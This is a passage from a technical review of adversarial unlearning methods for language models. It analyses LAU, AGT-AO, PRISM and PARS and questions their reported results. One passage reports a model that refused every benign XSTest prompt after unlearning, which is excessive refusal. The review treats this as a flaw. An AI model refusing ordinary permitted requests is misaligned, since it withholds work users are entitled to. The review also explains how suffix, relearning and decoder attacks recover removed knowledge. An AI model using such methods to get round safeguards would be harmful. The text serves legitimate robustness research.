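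The two-number example is pure injection. The best perturbation, κw/‖w‖, does not depend on h, so it would raise the probability of "Durham" after any question. A model that never learned where the King family settled could have the weights (−4, 2), and the attacker would get the same 0.56 from it. In a real network, the effect of a perturbation can depend on the question, so the attacker may also be able to make the question retrieve the stored fact again.

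If the perturbation reopens a route to the fact, the update closes that route, and a prompt that uses it should fail too. If the perturbation carries the answer, the update does little against a rewritten prompt that doesn't hint at the answer, and it may weaken other knowledge with the same answer, such as the cathedral. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later method with a similar loop, treats the worst perturbation as a proxy for the model's most vulnerable routes to retained knowledge, which is right only if the perturbation mostly reopens routes rather than carrying the answer.

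Yuan and colleagues found, in a single unlearned model, that a small random perturbation with no optimisation already gave better forgetting than plain NPO. A random vector contains no information about the answer, so at least some of LAU's benefit comes from perturbing the model during training, not from searching for the stored fact. In the same model, forgetting improved with more inner steps and then got worse. If the inner search only found ways to recover stored facts, a more thorough search should produce a better update, as Danskin's theorem suggests. Forgetting may have worsened because the attacker became strong enough to inject answers, or because it made training unstable.

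No published test seems to separate the two effects, but the false-answer check for suffix searches would be easy to adapt. A developer could compare the smallest budget κ that makes the correct answer likely with the smallest that does the same for a false one. If the two are about equal, the attacker is injecting the answer. If the correct answer needs a much smaller budget, the model probably still retains some knowledge of it.

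The training loop could also keep the perturbation from encoding the answer. Instead of optimising a vector for each question, the developer could learn one vector on half of the questions about a person and update the weights on the other half with that vector in place. As with held-out test questions, any answers the vector recovered would have to come mostly from the model. This takes no more compute than LAU. The attacks would be weaker, which might leave more of the stored knowledge untouched, but the updates would target knowledge that the model actually has.

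## What did latent adversarial unlearning achieve in its own experiments?

Yuan and colleagues tested LAU mainly on RWKU. As in their suffix experiments, they trained ten models for one epoch each, each to forget a different famous person, and averaged the results. The forget loss was either gradient ascent or NPO. They used each forget loss alone, with the ordinary prediction loss on retain examples, and with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. They ran all six combinations with and without the attacker on the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which gives 12 pairs to compare.

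The table shows ROUGE-L recall in percent. The number before each arrow is for plain unlearning, and the number after is for the same method trained with the attacker.

| Method | Llama 3, forgotten person | Llama 3, neighbour knowledge | Llama 3.1, forgotten person | Llama 3.1, neighbour knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 | 66.2 | 72.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 → 57.2 | 79.8 → 74.0 | 52.4 → 30.2 | 41.4 → 24.3 |
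| Gradient ascent, prediction loss | 68.8 → 62.6 | 81.4 → 79.7 | 56.3 → 42.0 | 56.9 → 57.6 |
| Gradient ascent, KL divergence | 66.1 → 54.0 | 75.5 → 69.9 | 59.7 → 49.2 | 64.6 → 59.8 |
| NPO | 40.3 → 15.5 | 75.1 → 63.3 | 38.3 → 18.7 | 66.7 → 58.6 |
| NPO, prediction loss | 46.3 → 21.4 | 76.5 → 70.5 | 40.5 → 20.2 | 70.3 → 61.1 |
| NPO, KL divergence | 45.4 → 19.5 | 77.6 → 69.4 | 41.4 → 20.7 | 71.6 → 63.0 |

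Adding the attacker lowered recall about the forgotten person in all 12 pairs. It helped NPO most, cutting the remaining recall by at least half on both models. But neighbour recall also fell in 11 of the 12 pairs. On Llama 3, plain NPO lowered neighbour recall by 12.5 points, and AdvNPO lowered it by 24.3.

Adding a retain loss recovered 6 to 7 of those points but reduced forgetting by 4 to 6 points. It might have recovered more with different retain examples. Yuan and colleagues used texts about people unrelated to the target, so the retain loss did not directly protect the facts closest to the forgotten ones.

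The worst result came from AdvGA on Llama 3.1 without a retain loss. Plain gradient ascent had already damaged neighbour knowledge more than knowledge of the target, and adding the attacker left neighbour recall at a third of its original level. The model's score on general trivia fell from 61.2 to 28.8. It had lost factual knowledge in general, so its low recall about the forgotten person is not evidence of successful unlearning.

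One way to combine the two columns is to subtract recall about the forgotten person from neighbour recall, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) does when tuning unlearning methods on RWKU. LAU improves this score for every pair. NPO with the KL divergence rises from 32.2 to 49.9 on Llama 3, and even AdvGA on Llama 3.1 rises from −11.0 to −5.9. This is the best evidence for LAU in the table, although more plain training can also raise the score.

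RWKU's hand-checked attack questions test robustness more directly. On Llama 3, AdvNPO lowered recall on them from 35.3% to 12.0%. But plain NPO's recall was already slightly lower on attack questions than on direct ones (39.0%), so AdvNPO had no gap to close. Gradient ascent left recall at 64.6% on direct questions and 68.5% on attack questions. AdvGA lowered recall by 16.4 points on direct questions but only 8.0 on attack questions, so the gap grew from 3.9 points to 12.3. The gap also grew with each of the two retain losses. On Llama 3.1 it shrank in all three versions, by at most 3.7 points. AdvGA therefore made the models forget more, but did little to close the gap between attack and direct questions.

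### The percentages in the abstract

Yuan and colleagues write in their abstract that AdvGA and AdvNPO improve unlearning "by over 53.5%" and reduce neighbour knowledge by less than 11.6%. Only three of the 12 pairs improve unlearning by that much, and seven keep the loss of neighbour knowledge within 11.6%. The only pairs that do both are the two versions of NPO with a retain loss on Llama 3.

The figures probably come from a single method. NPO with the KL divergence reduced recall about the forgotten person by 57.0% on Llama 3 and 50.0% on Llama 3.1, an average of exactly 53.5%. The neighbour losses were 10.6% and 12.0%, which average to the 11.3% given in the introduction. The 11.6% in the abstract looks like a mistake. If this is right, Yuan and colleagues averaged one method's results on two models and presented the average as a bound that holds for all of them.

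These are also relative changes, measured from the plain unlearned model. The 10.6% is the fall in neighbour recall from 77.6 to 69.4. Compared with the original model's 87.6, recall fell by 20.8%, and plain NPO had already caused about half of that loss.

Yuan and colleagues also report "almost no impact" on general capabilities, which is mostly right apart from AdvGA's collapse on Llama 3.1. But AdvNPO without a retain loss lowered the fluency score on Llama 3 from 704.6 to 663.1. The score measures how varied a model's word sequences are, so a fall suggests more repetition.

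RWKU also includes a membership test, which estimates whether a model was trained on a text from how well the model predicts it. Jin and colleagues say that a model that has forgotten someone should have a much higher loss on passages about that person than on unrelated passages. On Llama 3 this difference rose from 21.9 with NPO to 31.2 with AdvNPO, which favours LAU. The Llama 3.1 results are odd because the loss on passages about the forgotten person fell from 223.5 in the original model to 108.3 after AdvNPO, which would mean that the unlearned model predicts these passages far better than the original did. The loss on unrelated passages fell just as steeply, so a change in how the test was run is a more likely explanation than improved memory. Yuan and colleagues do not comment on the drop.

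### News articles

The preprint's appendix adds results on MUSE, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been trained on news articles. Yuan and colleagues trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best trade-off between forgetting and utility. Three scores measure how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original when given its opening words, how well the model answers questions about the forgotten articles, and how well it answers questions about material it should keep.

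| Method | Copying forgotten articles | Questions about forgotten articles | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.5 → 22.8 | 53.8 → 41.7 | 44.4 → 39.6 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction loss | 63.1 → 42.0 | 61.4 → 49.0 | 50.4 → 38.8 |
| Gradient ascent, KL divergence | 66.1 → 49.7 | 62.9 → 58.8 | 50.9 → 52.2 |
| NPO | 10.6 → 10.9 | 9.4 → 6.1 | 11.0 → 7.3 |
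| NPO, prediction loss | 35.2 → 26.3 | 52.1 → 45.6 | 40.2 → 39.7 |
| NPO, KL divergence | 30.1 → 25.5 | 54.8 → 43.1 | 48.9 → 43.4 |

The largest improvement, AdvGA's 69% reduction in copying, is measured against plain gradient ascent. In all three versions, plain gradient ascent made the model copy more than it had before unlearning. Compared with the original model, AdvGA's reduction is still 61%.

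NPO without a retain loss destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained material, with or without the attacker. The most convincing gain was for NPO with the prediction loss, where adding the attacker lowered the score on questions about the forgotten articles from 52.1 to 45.6 and barely changed retained knowledge. But 45.6 is more than 70% of the score before unlearning, so most of the knowledge survived.

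LAU did not help with privacy. MUSE's privacy score should be close to zero, and the original model, which had trained on the articles, scores −99.8. The adversarially trained models scored between −82.2 and −100, so a membership test could still detect that they had trained on the articles. Plain NPO did much better, at −25.4, but adding the attacker worsened its score to −95.5. MUSE also tests larger forget sets and successive requests to forget, but Yuan and colleagues left those tests for future work.

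### Which layer to perturb, and for how many steps

The experiments that favoured shallow layers and a moderate number of inner steps (Yuan and colleagues tried zero to eight) all used a single model, which had been trained to forget one person. With about 66 questions, one answer moves the average by 1.5 points, and at a recall of around 20%, chance alone gives an uncertainty of roughly five points either way. The failure at the embeddings and the advantage over plain NPO are probably large enough to be real, but the worsening with too many steps may be due to chance.

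Yuan and colleagues attribute the advantage of shallow layers to their greater influence on the output. A result from Jin and colleagues suggests another reason. When they fine-tuned only four consecutive layers of Llama 3 and froze the rest, unlearning worked best in the early layers, possibly because these store more factual knowledge. If the model has already retrieved a fact by layer 20, a perturbation there cannot help retrieve it, so training against that perturbation corrects little.

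The paper says the perturbation fails at the embeddings because it changes the whole prompt instead of just adding a suffix, but by that reasoning it should fail at layer 4 too. The RWKU training texts are also passages about a person, not questions, so the perturbation has no suffix to imitate at any layer.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* finds that chatbots trained against perturbed embeddings also resist jailbreaks written in ordinary tokens. Perturbing embeddings can therefore work in other settings, so an unsuitable budget κ remains the more likely cause.

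Two further runs would help to show why perturbing the embeddings failed. One would set the perturbation budget κ at each layer to the same fraction of the activations' typical length. If perturbing the embeddings then works, the problem was the budget. The other would use questions as training texts and perturb only the embeddings of the tokens after the question. If Yuan and colleagues are right, this should succeed even though perturbing the whole prompt failed.

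### Suffix search against the hardened models

Yuan and colleagues also ran the Dynamic Unlearning Attack on ten models trained with AdvNPO. They searched for suffixes on the test questions, using either the unlearned model or the original, and compared the results with those for plain NPO. They did not attack AdvGA or try suffixes learned on other questions.

They report that the attack raised recall nearly twice as much in the undefended models as in the hardened ones. They plot only the increase over the score without an attack, and the two groups start from very different scores. Suppose that the undefended models gained about 15 points, the most that plain NPO models gained in the earlier attack on the same kind of questions. The hardened models would then have gained about 8. With starting scores of roughly 40% and 15%, this gives:

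| | Plain NPO | AdvNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Recall before the attack | 40% | 15% |
| Recall under attack | 55% | 23% |
| Increase in points | 15 | 8 |
| Increase relative to the starting score | 38% | 53% |
| Share of forgotten recall restored | 50% | 15% |

The last row is the most useful of these measures because it gives the increase as a share of the recall that unlearning had removed, which was about 30 points for NPO and 55 for AdvNPO. By this measure, the hardened models are much more robust than "nearly twice" suggests. Their relative increase is larger, but mostly because their recall starts so low.

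The 8 points may not be surviving knowledge, since a search on the test questions can put parts of the answers into the suffix. Suffixes found on the original model are a better guide to what an outsider could do. These had little effect on the AdvNPO models, though they worked nearly as well as the other suffixes against plain NPO. AdvNPO probably changes the model more, so a suffix fitted to the original no longer works well. Longer training with plain NPO might have the same effect.

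### Would plain NPO have done as well?

Training harder can make almost any unlearning method remove more of the target knowledge, but it usually removes more neighbour knowledge too. AdvNPO should therefore be compared with a plain NPO model that has lost the same amount of neighbour knowledge. Yuan and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they do not report their learning rates or how they chose them.

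The RWKU benchmark paper provides a rough substitute. Jin and colleagues ran plain NPO and gradient ascent on the same Llama 3 model, but they trained for three epochs instead of one, searched over learning rates for each method, and averaged results over 100 people. The original model scores slightly differently on the two sets of people, so the table below gives recall as a share of the original model's.

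| Run on Llama 3 | Recall left about the forgotten person | Neighbour recall left |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Yuan and colleagues | 89% | 91% |
| AdvGA, Yuan and colleagues | 74% | 84% |
| Gradient ascent, Jin and colleagues | 53% | 87% |
| NPO, Yuan and colleagues | 52% | 86% |
| NPO, Jin and colleagues | 33% | 80% |
| AdvNPO with prediction loss, Yuan and colleagues | 28% | 80% |
| AdvNPO with KL divergence, Yuan and colleagues | 25% | 79% |
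| AdvNPO, Yuan and colleagues | 20% | 72% |

The plain gradient ascent of Jin and colleagues beats AdvGA on both forgetting and neighbour knowledge. Their plain NPO keeps as much neighbour knowledge as AdvNPO with the prediction loss, and leaves 33% of the recall about the forgotten person, compared with 28% for AdvNPO. Against the weaker baseline of Yuan and colleagues, AdvNPO appears to cut recall by more than half. Most of LAU's apparent gain in forgetting could therefore come from comparing it with plain methods that were trained too little.

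The remaining five points may be a real benefit, but they could easily be due to chance, because there were only ten people in one experiment and 100 in the other. The plain method has no advantage in compute either. A LAU step takes about 3.6 times as much computation as an ordinary step, so one epoch of LAU takes more computation than three epochs of plain training.

Small changes in settings can alter these results greatly, so a comparison at one setting per method can favour either side. In a later experiment on RWKU with a smaller model, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that gradient ascent with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ left the model with substantial knowledge of the people it was meant to forget. At 7 × 10⁻⁸, accuracy on direct questions fell to 2.3%, even when a correct answer to any of several rewordings counted as a success, but neighbour knowledge and fluency suffered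 badly.

There is a cheap way to compare methods at equal neighbour loss. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) mixes the weights of the original model, θ_0, with those of the unlearned model, θ_u:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

Lowering α from 1 towards 0 gradually restores what the model lost, so researchers can bring different methods to the same level of retention and then compare how much each has forgotten. The same work finds that tuning hyperparameters often misses the desired level of retention, while mixing reaches it smoothly, and that many claimed improvements do not hold up when compared with the best available trade-offs between removal and retention. *GRU* (2025) applies this calibration to gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, at 85%, 90% and 95% retention.

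For LAU, this would mean mixing AdvNPO's weights with the original model's until neighbour recall on Llama 3 rises from 63.3% to plain NPO's 75.1%. If recall about the forgotten person is then still well below 40.3%, AdvNPO forgets more selectively than the plain NPO model it was compared with. Running the suffix search on both models at that point would test whether the robustness remains without the extra damage to neighbour knowledge. A well-tuned plain NPO model should get the same test, because it is the strongest competitor and nobody has yet attacked it with these suffixes.

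## How have later methods changed the training loop?

LAU attacks every batch from the first step, perturbs a single layer, and relies on the retain loss to protect everything else. It also damaged neighbour knowledge in almost every run. Later methods change when the attack runs, what it may alter, and what happens when forgetting and retaining pull the weights in opposite directions.

### Attacking only when training is stable

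In *AGTAO*, Li and colleagues argue that unlearning is unstable in its early steps, and that an attack at this stage can ruin a model before it becomes robust. Their method, AGT-AO, therefore delays the attack:

1. Train for one epoch (of five) without any attack.
2. Record the length of the loss gradient at the end of that epoch, and set a threshold τ at 0.6 times this length.
3. From then on, run the attack only at steps where the gradient is shorter than τ.

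The attack resembles LAU's. It perturbs layer 10 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and takes four steps, each of the form

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\delta + a\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\mathcal{L})\big)$$

where a is the step size and Π_ε cuts every number in δ back to between −ε and ε. LAU limits the length of the whole vector instead. With 4,096 numbers per activation vector, a limit of ε on each allows a length of up to 64ε. Li and colleagues don't report ε, so the strength of their attacker is as hard to judge as LAU's.

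Their forget loss is SimNPO's with an added constant α. Rearranged, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{forget} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\alpha}\,p^{\beta/|y|}\big)\Big]$$

where p is the probability of the forgotten answer and |y| is its number of tokens. Like NPO's, its gradient fades as the answer becomes unlikely. The gate therefore tends to open when plain training has almost stopped suppressing answers, which is also when an attacker has the most to add. Li and colleagues describe the gradient's length as a proxy for how curved the loss surface is. That isn't quite right, since a straight slope can be steep without any curvature, but a short gradient is a reasonable sign that training has settled.

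The other change deals with conflicts. Write g_f for the gradient of the forget loss and g_r for that of the retain loss. If their dot product is negative, a step that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss. AGT-AO then adds a penalty:

$$R_{AO} = \mathbb{1}\big[g_f\cdot g_r<0\big]\left(\frac{1-\cos(g_f,g_r)}{2}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Li and colleagues set γ to 1. With only two weights and gradients g_f = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2), the dot product is −2, the cosine is about −0.32, and the penalty is about 0.66. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, but the slightest conflict raises it to just over 0.5, so it is less gradual than the term "soft penalty" suggests. Training against it properly also requires second derivatives, because the penalty is a function of gradients, and the paper does not explain how the method computes them.

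### What AGT-AO achieved

The TOFU task was to forget 20 invented authors. Li and colleagues measure memory with a Knowledge Unlearning Ratio (KUR), the average of four scores: the share of answer tokens the model reproduces exactly, how little of the answer it needs to see to complete the rest, the probability it gives the answer, and ROUGE-L. They report forget quality, TOFU's p-value, as a logarithm, so values near zero are best.

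| Model | KUR | Forget quality | Utility | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.91 | −46.91 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Reference model | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.20 | −13.96 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| RMU | 0.14 | −14.20 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.05 | −12.50 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AGT-AO | 0.01 | −9.43 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

AGT-AO was the only method in the table to keep all of the model's utility. Its KUR of 0.01 is less impressive. Li and colleagues treat a lower KUR as better, but a model that never learned about the authors scores 0.29, presumably because a wrong answer in normal prose still shares words with the right one. The AGT-AO model therefore behaves quite unlike one that never saw the data. In the printed example, it apologises and says it has no information about the author. AGT-AO also has the best forget quality of any method,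 but its p-value is still below 0.0001, so the test easily distinguishes it from the reference model.

On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, AGT-AO cut accuracy from 44.0% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give. Latent adversarial training reached 26.4%, and plain gradient ascent with the KL divergence reached 26.7%. AGT-AO preserved more of the model's other knowledge. It scored 58.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 58.1% before unlearning and 55.9% for latent adversarial training. On MMLU's computer security questions, which are close to the forgotten material, AGT-AO scored 68%, latent adversarial training 46%, and the gradient ascent model 32%.

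We cannot tell from these comparisons whether AGT-AO beats LAU. The "latent adversarial training" in the tables is a different method, which comes from work on refusals and minimises −log(1 − p) under attack, and Li and colleagues did not run AdvNPO.

They also removed parts of AGT-AO one at a time. Without the conflict penalty, utility fell from 0.59 to 0.39. Without the gate, KUR rose from 0.01 to 0.60, which they take as evidence that early attacks destabilise training. But the latent adversarial training baseline has no gate either, and its KUR was 0.05, so the instability may come from something particular to AGT-AO, such as its penalty or an unusually large ε.

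The version without any attack had a KUR of 0.94, higher than before unlearning, although SimNPO with a retain loss has nearly the same objective and scored 0.20. Either the conflict penalty blocked forgetting almost completely or that run failed. There are other reasons to treat the numbers with care. One baseline has a KUR of 1.44, but KUR is an average of four fractions, so it cannot exceed 1. In an example about a retained author, the paper gives AGT-AO's reply a ROUGE-L of 0.98, but only 8 of the reference answer's 17 words appear in the reply in the same order, which gives 0.47.

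Li and colleagues made a measurement that bears on whether a latent attacker recalls the answer or injects it. They compared the perturbations the attack had found with vectors for ten names from the forget set and ten from the retain set. The perturbations had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the forget-set names and almost none with the retain-set names. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that the attacker reconstructs the target concept inside the model. But injection would give the same result, since a perturbation that already points towards a forgotten name can supply that name. Running the same comparison on the reference model would help distinguish the two, because perturbations there cannot draw on stored knowledge.

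Li and colleagues compressed the unlearned models' weights to four bits, fine-tuned the models on the forget set, and ran membership tests. AGT-AO relearned the forgotten facts more slowly than RMU and latent adversarial training. The paper's opening figure shows AGT-AO resisting a jailbreak, but the experiments include no learned prompts, and it is unknown how the method would fare against a suffix, a soft prompt or a rewritten question.

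### Searching the weights as well as the activations

An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a prompt, because fine-tuning on a few forgotten examples (relearning) brings much of the knowledge back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat this as another min-max problem, in which the inner step perturbs the weights instead of the input. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, combine that idea with a defence of the activations. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

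1. Before unlearning, take the original model's activations at one late layer and average them over the tokens of each text. Train a probe, a small classifier, to tell forget-set texts from harmless ones.
2. During the probe's training, also show it shifted activations z + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the probe's loss and ε is 0.01. Among all shifts that change no number by more than ε, this one raises the loss most, to a first approximation.
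3. Freeze the probe and start unlearning. The forget loss ℓ_f is NPO's plus a small multiple of −log p(harmless), where p(harmless) is the probability that the probe gives to the harmless class. This pushes forget-set activations towards the region that the probe considers safe.
4. At every step, look for the nearby weights at which forgetting is weakest, and compute the forget gradient there.
5. Remove the part of the forget gradient that lies along the retain gradient, then update the weights with both.

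Step 4 has a simple solution. If g is now the gradient of ℓ_f with respect to the weights, and the search may move the weights by a distance of at most ρ, the worst move is approximately ρg/‖g‖, and

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\Delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

The extra term favours weights around which the forget loss is flat, so that a small step by an attacker restores little.

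This search covers a tiny region. Yan and colleagues use a ρ of about 0.01. With their learning rate of 0.00001, one ordinary update could move the roughly seven billion weights of Llama 2 a total distance of up to about 0.8, about 80 times as far, and relearning takes dozens of such updates. The search may still help, since flatness nearby can extend further out, but it does not simulate a relearning attack.

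Step 5 is a stricter version of AGT-AO's penalty. It removes the component of g_f along g_r, so g_f = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2) give (3, 0), and to a first approximation the forget update no longer raises the retain loss. PRISM removes this component even when the dot product of the two gradients is positive. Li and colleagues tried a hard projection in place of their own penalty and got a utility of 0.47, compared with 0.59 for the penalty and 0.39 with neither.

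PRISM searches over both weights and activations, but only the search over weights runs at every step. The search over activations ends before unlearning begins, and it aims to mislead a probe classifier, not to obtain a forgotten answer. The probe was also trained on the original model's activations, and the activations change as unlearning proceeds. PRISM therefore never perturbs the current model's activations to bring back a fact, whereas LAU does so at every batch.

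For the Harry Potter books in MUSE, Yan and colleagues report the following scores before any attack:

| Method | Copying the books | Questions about the books | Questions about retained material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO with retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| NPO with weight search | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 1.0 | 6.0 | 46.4 |
| PRISM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.6 |
| PRISM without the probe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
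| PRISM without the weight search | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| PRISM without the projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |

All the NPO-based versions forget completely by these measures, so they differ only in how much other knowledge they keep, and the projection makes the largest difference. The probe was meant to defend against prompts, but it also preserved 13 points of retained knowledge, and the paper does not explain why. The nearest competitor is RMU with latent adversarial training, a method from Sheshadri and colleagues that does attack the current model's activations. PRISM leads it by only about three points.

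Yan and colleagues rank methods by an Unlearn Score, the geometric mean of forgetting, privacy and utility. PRISM comes first on every dataset, with 0.860 on the books and 0.522 on news articles. The ranking is fragile because they rescale forgetting and privacy so that the worst method in the comparison gets zero, which makes its total zero too. Adding a very bad method can therefore raise the other methods' scores. On WMDP with Llama 2, PRISM scores 0.521 and NPO with a retain loss scores 0.519.

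After PRISM training on WMDP, Llama 2 refused every prompt in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, up from 87.8% for the original model. Yan and colleagues attribute this partly to NPO, which also reached 100% on its own. A model that refuses this readily will reveal little under attack whether or not the knowledge is gone. The WMDP forget set also included harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, so some of the training is closer to teaching refusal than to removing facts.

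### Training against a decoder

An unlearned model can stop outputting a fact while its activations still contain it. In the two-number example of LAU, the weights (−4, 2) give the same logit however far the activations move along (1, 2), because the changes in the two activations have canceling effects on the logit. Information stored in that direction doesn't affect the answer, but different weights could still read it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove a general version of this for a language model's last layer. Their proof shows that such hiding is possible, but it doesn't show that unlearning causes it.

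To check whether it happens, they trained decoders, which are new output layers that produce text directly from a model's activations at a chosen layer. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. When asked about a news article in which Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, a model unlearned with NPO gave the year as 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On TOFU, almost every unlearning method leaked more through the decoders than through the model's ordinary output.

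Their remedy, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), puts these decoders in the loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

𝓛_f is NPO's loss, 𝓛_r is the retain loss, and L_p is a set of four layers. 𝓛_p is the decoders' total prediction loss on forget-set text, and φ* denotes the decoders that minimize it. The inner step trains the decoders to read out the forgotten text, and the outer step changes the model so that they fail. This attacker learns a better way to read the activations, whereas LAU's attacker changes them.

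A good inner attacker limits how far the loss can rise, which makes the minus sign less dangerous here than in gradient ascent. A decoder can always ignore the activations and give every token the same probability, which for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens means a loss of about 10.4 per token. The best decoder's loss can't exceed that, but a poorly trained decoder's loss can, and the model could then lower its objective by raising that decoder's loss without removing any information.

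Injection is also a risk here, because a decoder for Llama 2 has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), enough to memorise a small forget set. If the decoder is trained on the same texts used to compute 𝓛_p, the model may be training against what the decoder memorised. Training the decoders on half of the forget set and scoring them on the other half would reduce this risk. The leakage tests hold out questions, but TOFU's questions about one author overlap, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the same test on a reference model.

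PARS improves modestly on NPO in the paper's result tables. On TOFU, the model trained with PARS still gave 13.0% of the answers it was meant to forget, compared with 18.6% for NPO and 26.7% before unlearning. With 64 sampled replies per question, the leak rate was 73.7% for PARS and 75.9% for NPO. On MUSE's news articles, 75 steps of relearning brought copying back to 26.8 for PARS and 41.3 for NPO with weight search. The PARS figure is 35% lower, although the paper's text gives the reduction as 61%. The text also describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, which the 13.0% contradicts. Training with PARS took about two hours longer than with NPO.

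One score suggests that PARS suppresses the text too strongly. In a membership test on TOFU, where lower values are supposed to mean less memorisation, the other models scored between −1.8 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. A model that had never seen the text would be unlikely to assign it such a low probability, so an outsider could use the score to infer what the developer tried to remove.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also attacked the finished models with GCG, learning one suffix on some forget questions and testing it on others. PARS leaked the least, but the attack was weak. On the news articles, even the original model scored only 0.175 under the suffix, although it recalled 63.7% of the answers when asked normally. The two scores may use different versions of ROUGE, but a suffix that recovers so little from the original model is a poor test of whether the other models have forgotten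 the answers.

### Text attackers inside the loop

In all these methods, the attacker works on vectors or weights. In the REBEL paper, Rybak and colleagues propose, as future work, that developers train against the rewritten questions that such a search finds. Published unlearning methods that train language models against such questions, or against suffixes or soft prompts, seem to be rare or nonexistent.

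The closest existing work uses paraphrases. *Unlearning That Lasts* describes training on paraphrased questions from one small language model and testing on paraphrases from three others. Yan and colleagues sampled part of their WMDP forget set from paraphrased questions. Both methods make the training data more varied, but neither searches for the wordings the current model resists least. Other researchers deliberately use paraphrases only for testing. For *SAUL* (2026), a language model reworded each TOFU question once, with instructions to copy no more than three consecutive words.

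A precedent comes from diffusion models, which generate images from text prompts. Developers can make these models unlearn a concept such as nudity, but attackers have found prompts that bring it back. In 2024, Yimeng Zhang and colleagues introduced AdvUnlearn, which searches for such prompts within the unlearning loop. Simple adversarial training made the images worse, so they added a loss on prompts that the model should still handle well. They also found that hardening the text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors, was more effective than hardening the network that produces the image.

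The compute required is one obstacle to doing the same with language models. A full REBEL search on TOFU's 400 questions could require about 1.7 million replies from the target model (400 × 4,220), while five epochs of ordinary training use each question five times. A developer could make this practical by searching once per epoch with perhaps 100 rewrites per question, which takes 40,000 replies per epoch, and by reusing old rewrites as R2D2 reuses suffixes.

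The harder problem is that some successful rewrites contain the answer, like the ones that mention Karachi. Training against them teaches the model to avoid the word without removing the fact, and may damage what the model knows about the city. On TOFU, the developer could discard any rewrite that makes the reference model give the answer too. No reference model exists for facts about real people, so there the developer could use a weaker filter and drop any rewrite that contains a word from the answer.

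## Does robustness to one kind of attacker carry over to kinds it was not trained against?

Almost every training loop described so far simulates an attacker who changes activations or weights, but most people who query a model can only send it text. A developer who trains against the first kind of attacker but worries about the second is relying on transfer, meaning that robustness to one kind of attacker carries over to another.

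### When transfer should hold

The simplest text attack is a rewrite that replaces one word and keeps the number of tokens the same. It changes the activations at the layer that the developer perturbed during training by some amount Δ. If Δ is no longer than the perturbation budget κ, it is one of the perturbations that the inner attacker could have chosen, so

$$\pi_\theta\big(y\mid a(x)\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\pi_\theta(y\mid x;\delta)$$

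Here a(x) is the rewritten question and y is the forgotten answer. The left-hand side can't exceed the right-hand side, which training pushes down. However, training does this only for questions like those in the forget set, and how well it works depends on how close the inner search gets to the maximum. LAU's search takes six steps, so a more thorough attacker may find an attack it missed.

LAU perturbs only layer 4, but this matters little for text attacks. The later layers compute the answer from layer 4's activations alone, so every prompt must affect the answer through those activations. The bound doesn't cover an attacker who edits the activations at layer 20, because that edit bypasses layer 4.

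The positions of the perturbed tokens matter more. Because a Llama model processes tokens from left to right, a suffix leaves the activations at the question's tokens unchanged, while a prefix can change all of them. Both add tokens that the model can use when it writes the answer.

| Attack | Activations at the question's tokens | New tokens the answer can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Training perturbation on the question's tokens | Different, by up to κ | None |
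| Suffix, or soft prompt after the question | The same | Yes |
| Prefix, or earlier turns of a conversation | Different | Yes |
| Opening words that the attacker writes into the reply | The same | Yes |

A prefix can thus affect the answer in two ways, and training on perturbed question tokens imitates one of them. It does not imitate the only way a suffix can affect the answer.

In the two-number example with weights (−11, 2), no perturbation of length 0.5 could raise the probability of the forgotten answer above 0.12, but a suffix can. Suppose the attacker adds a suffix token with activations s = (−1, 0), and the last token before the answer averages s with the question's activations h before the model applies the weights. The logit is then (−7.6 + 11)/2 = 1.7, and the probability is 0.85. The suffix leaves h unchanged, but the average lies 0.95 away from h, almost twice the budget of 0.5.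 If the last token gives the suffix a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the average lies 0.38 away from h, and the probability is only 0.02.

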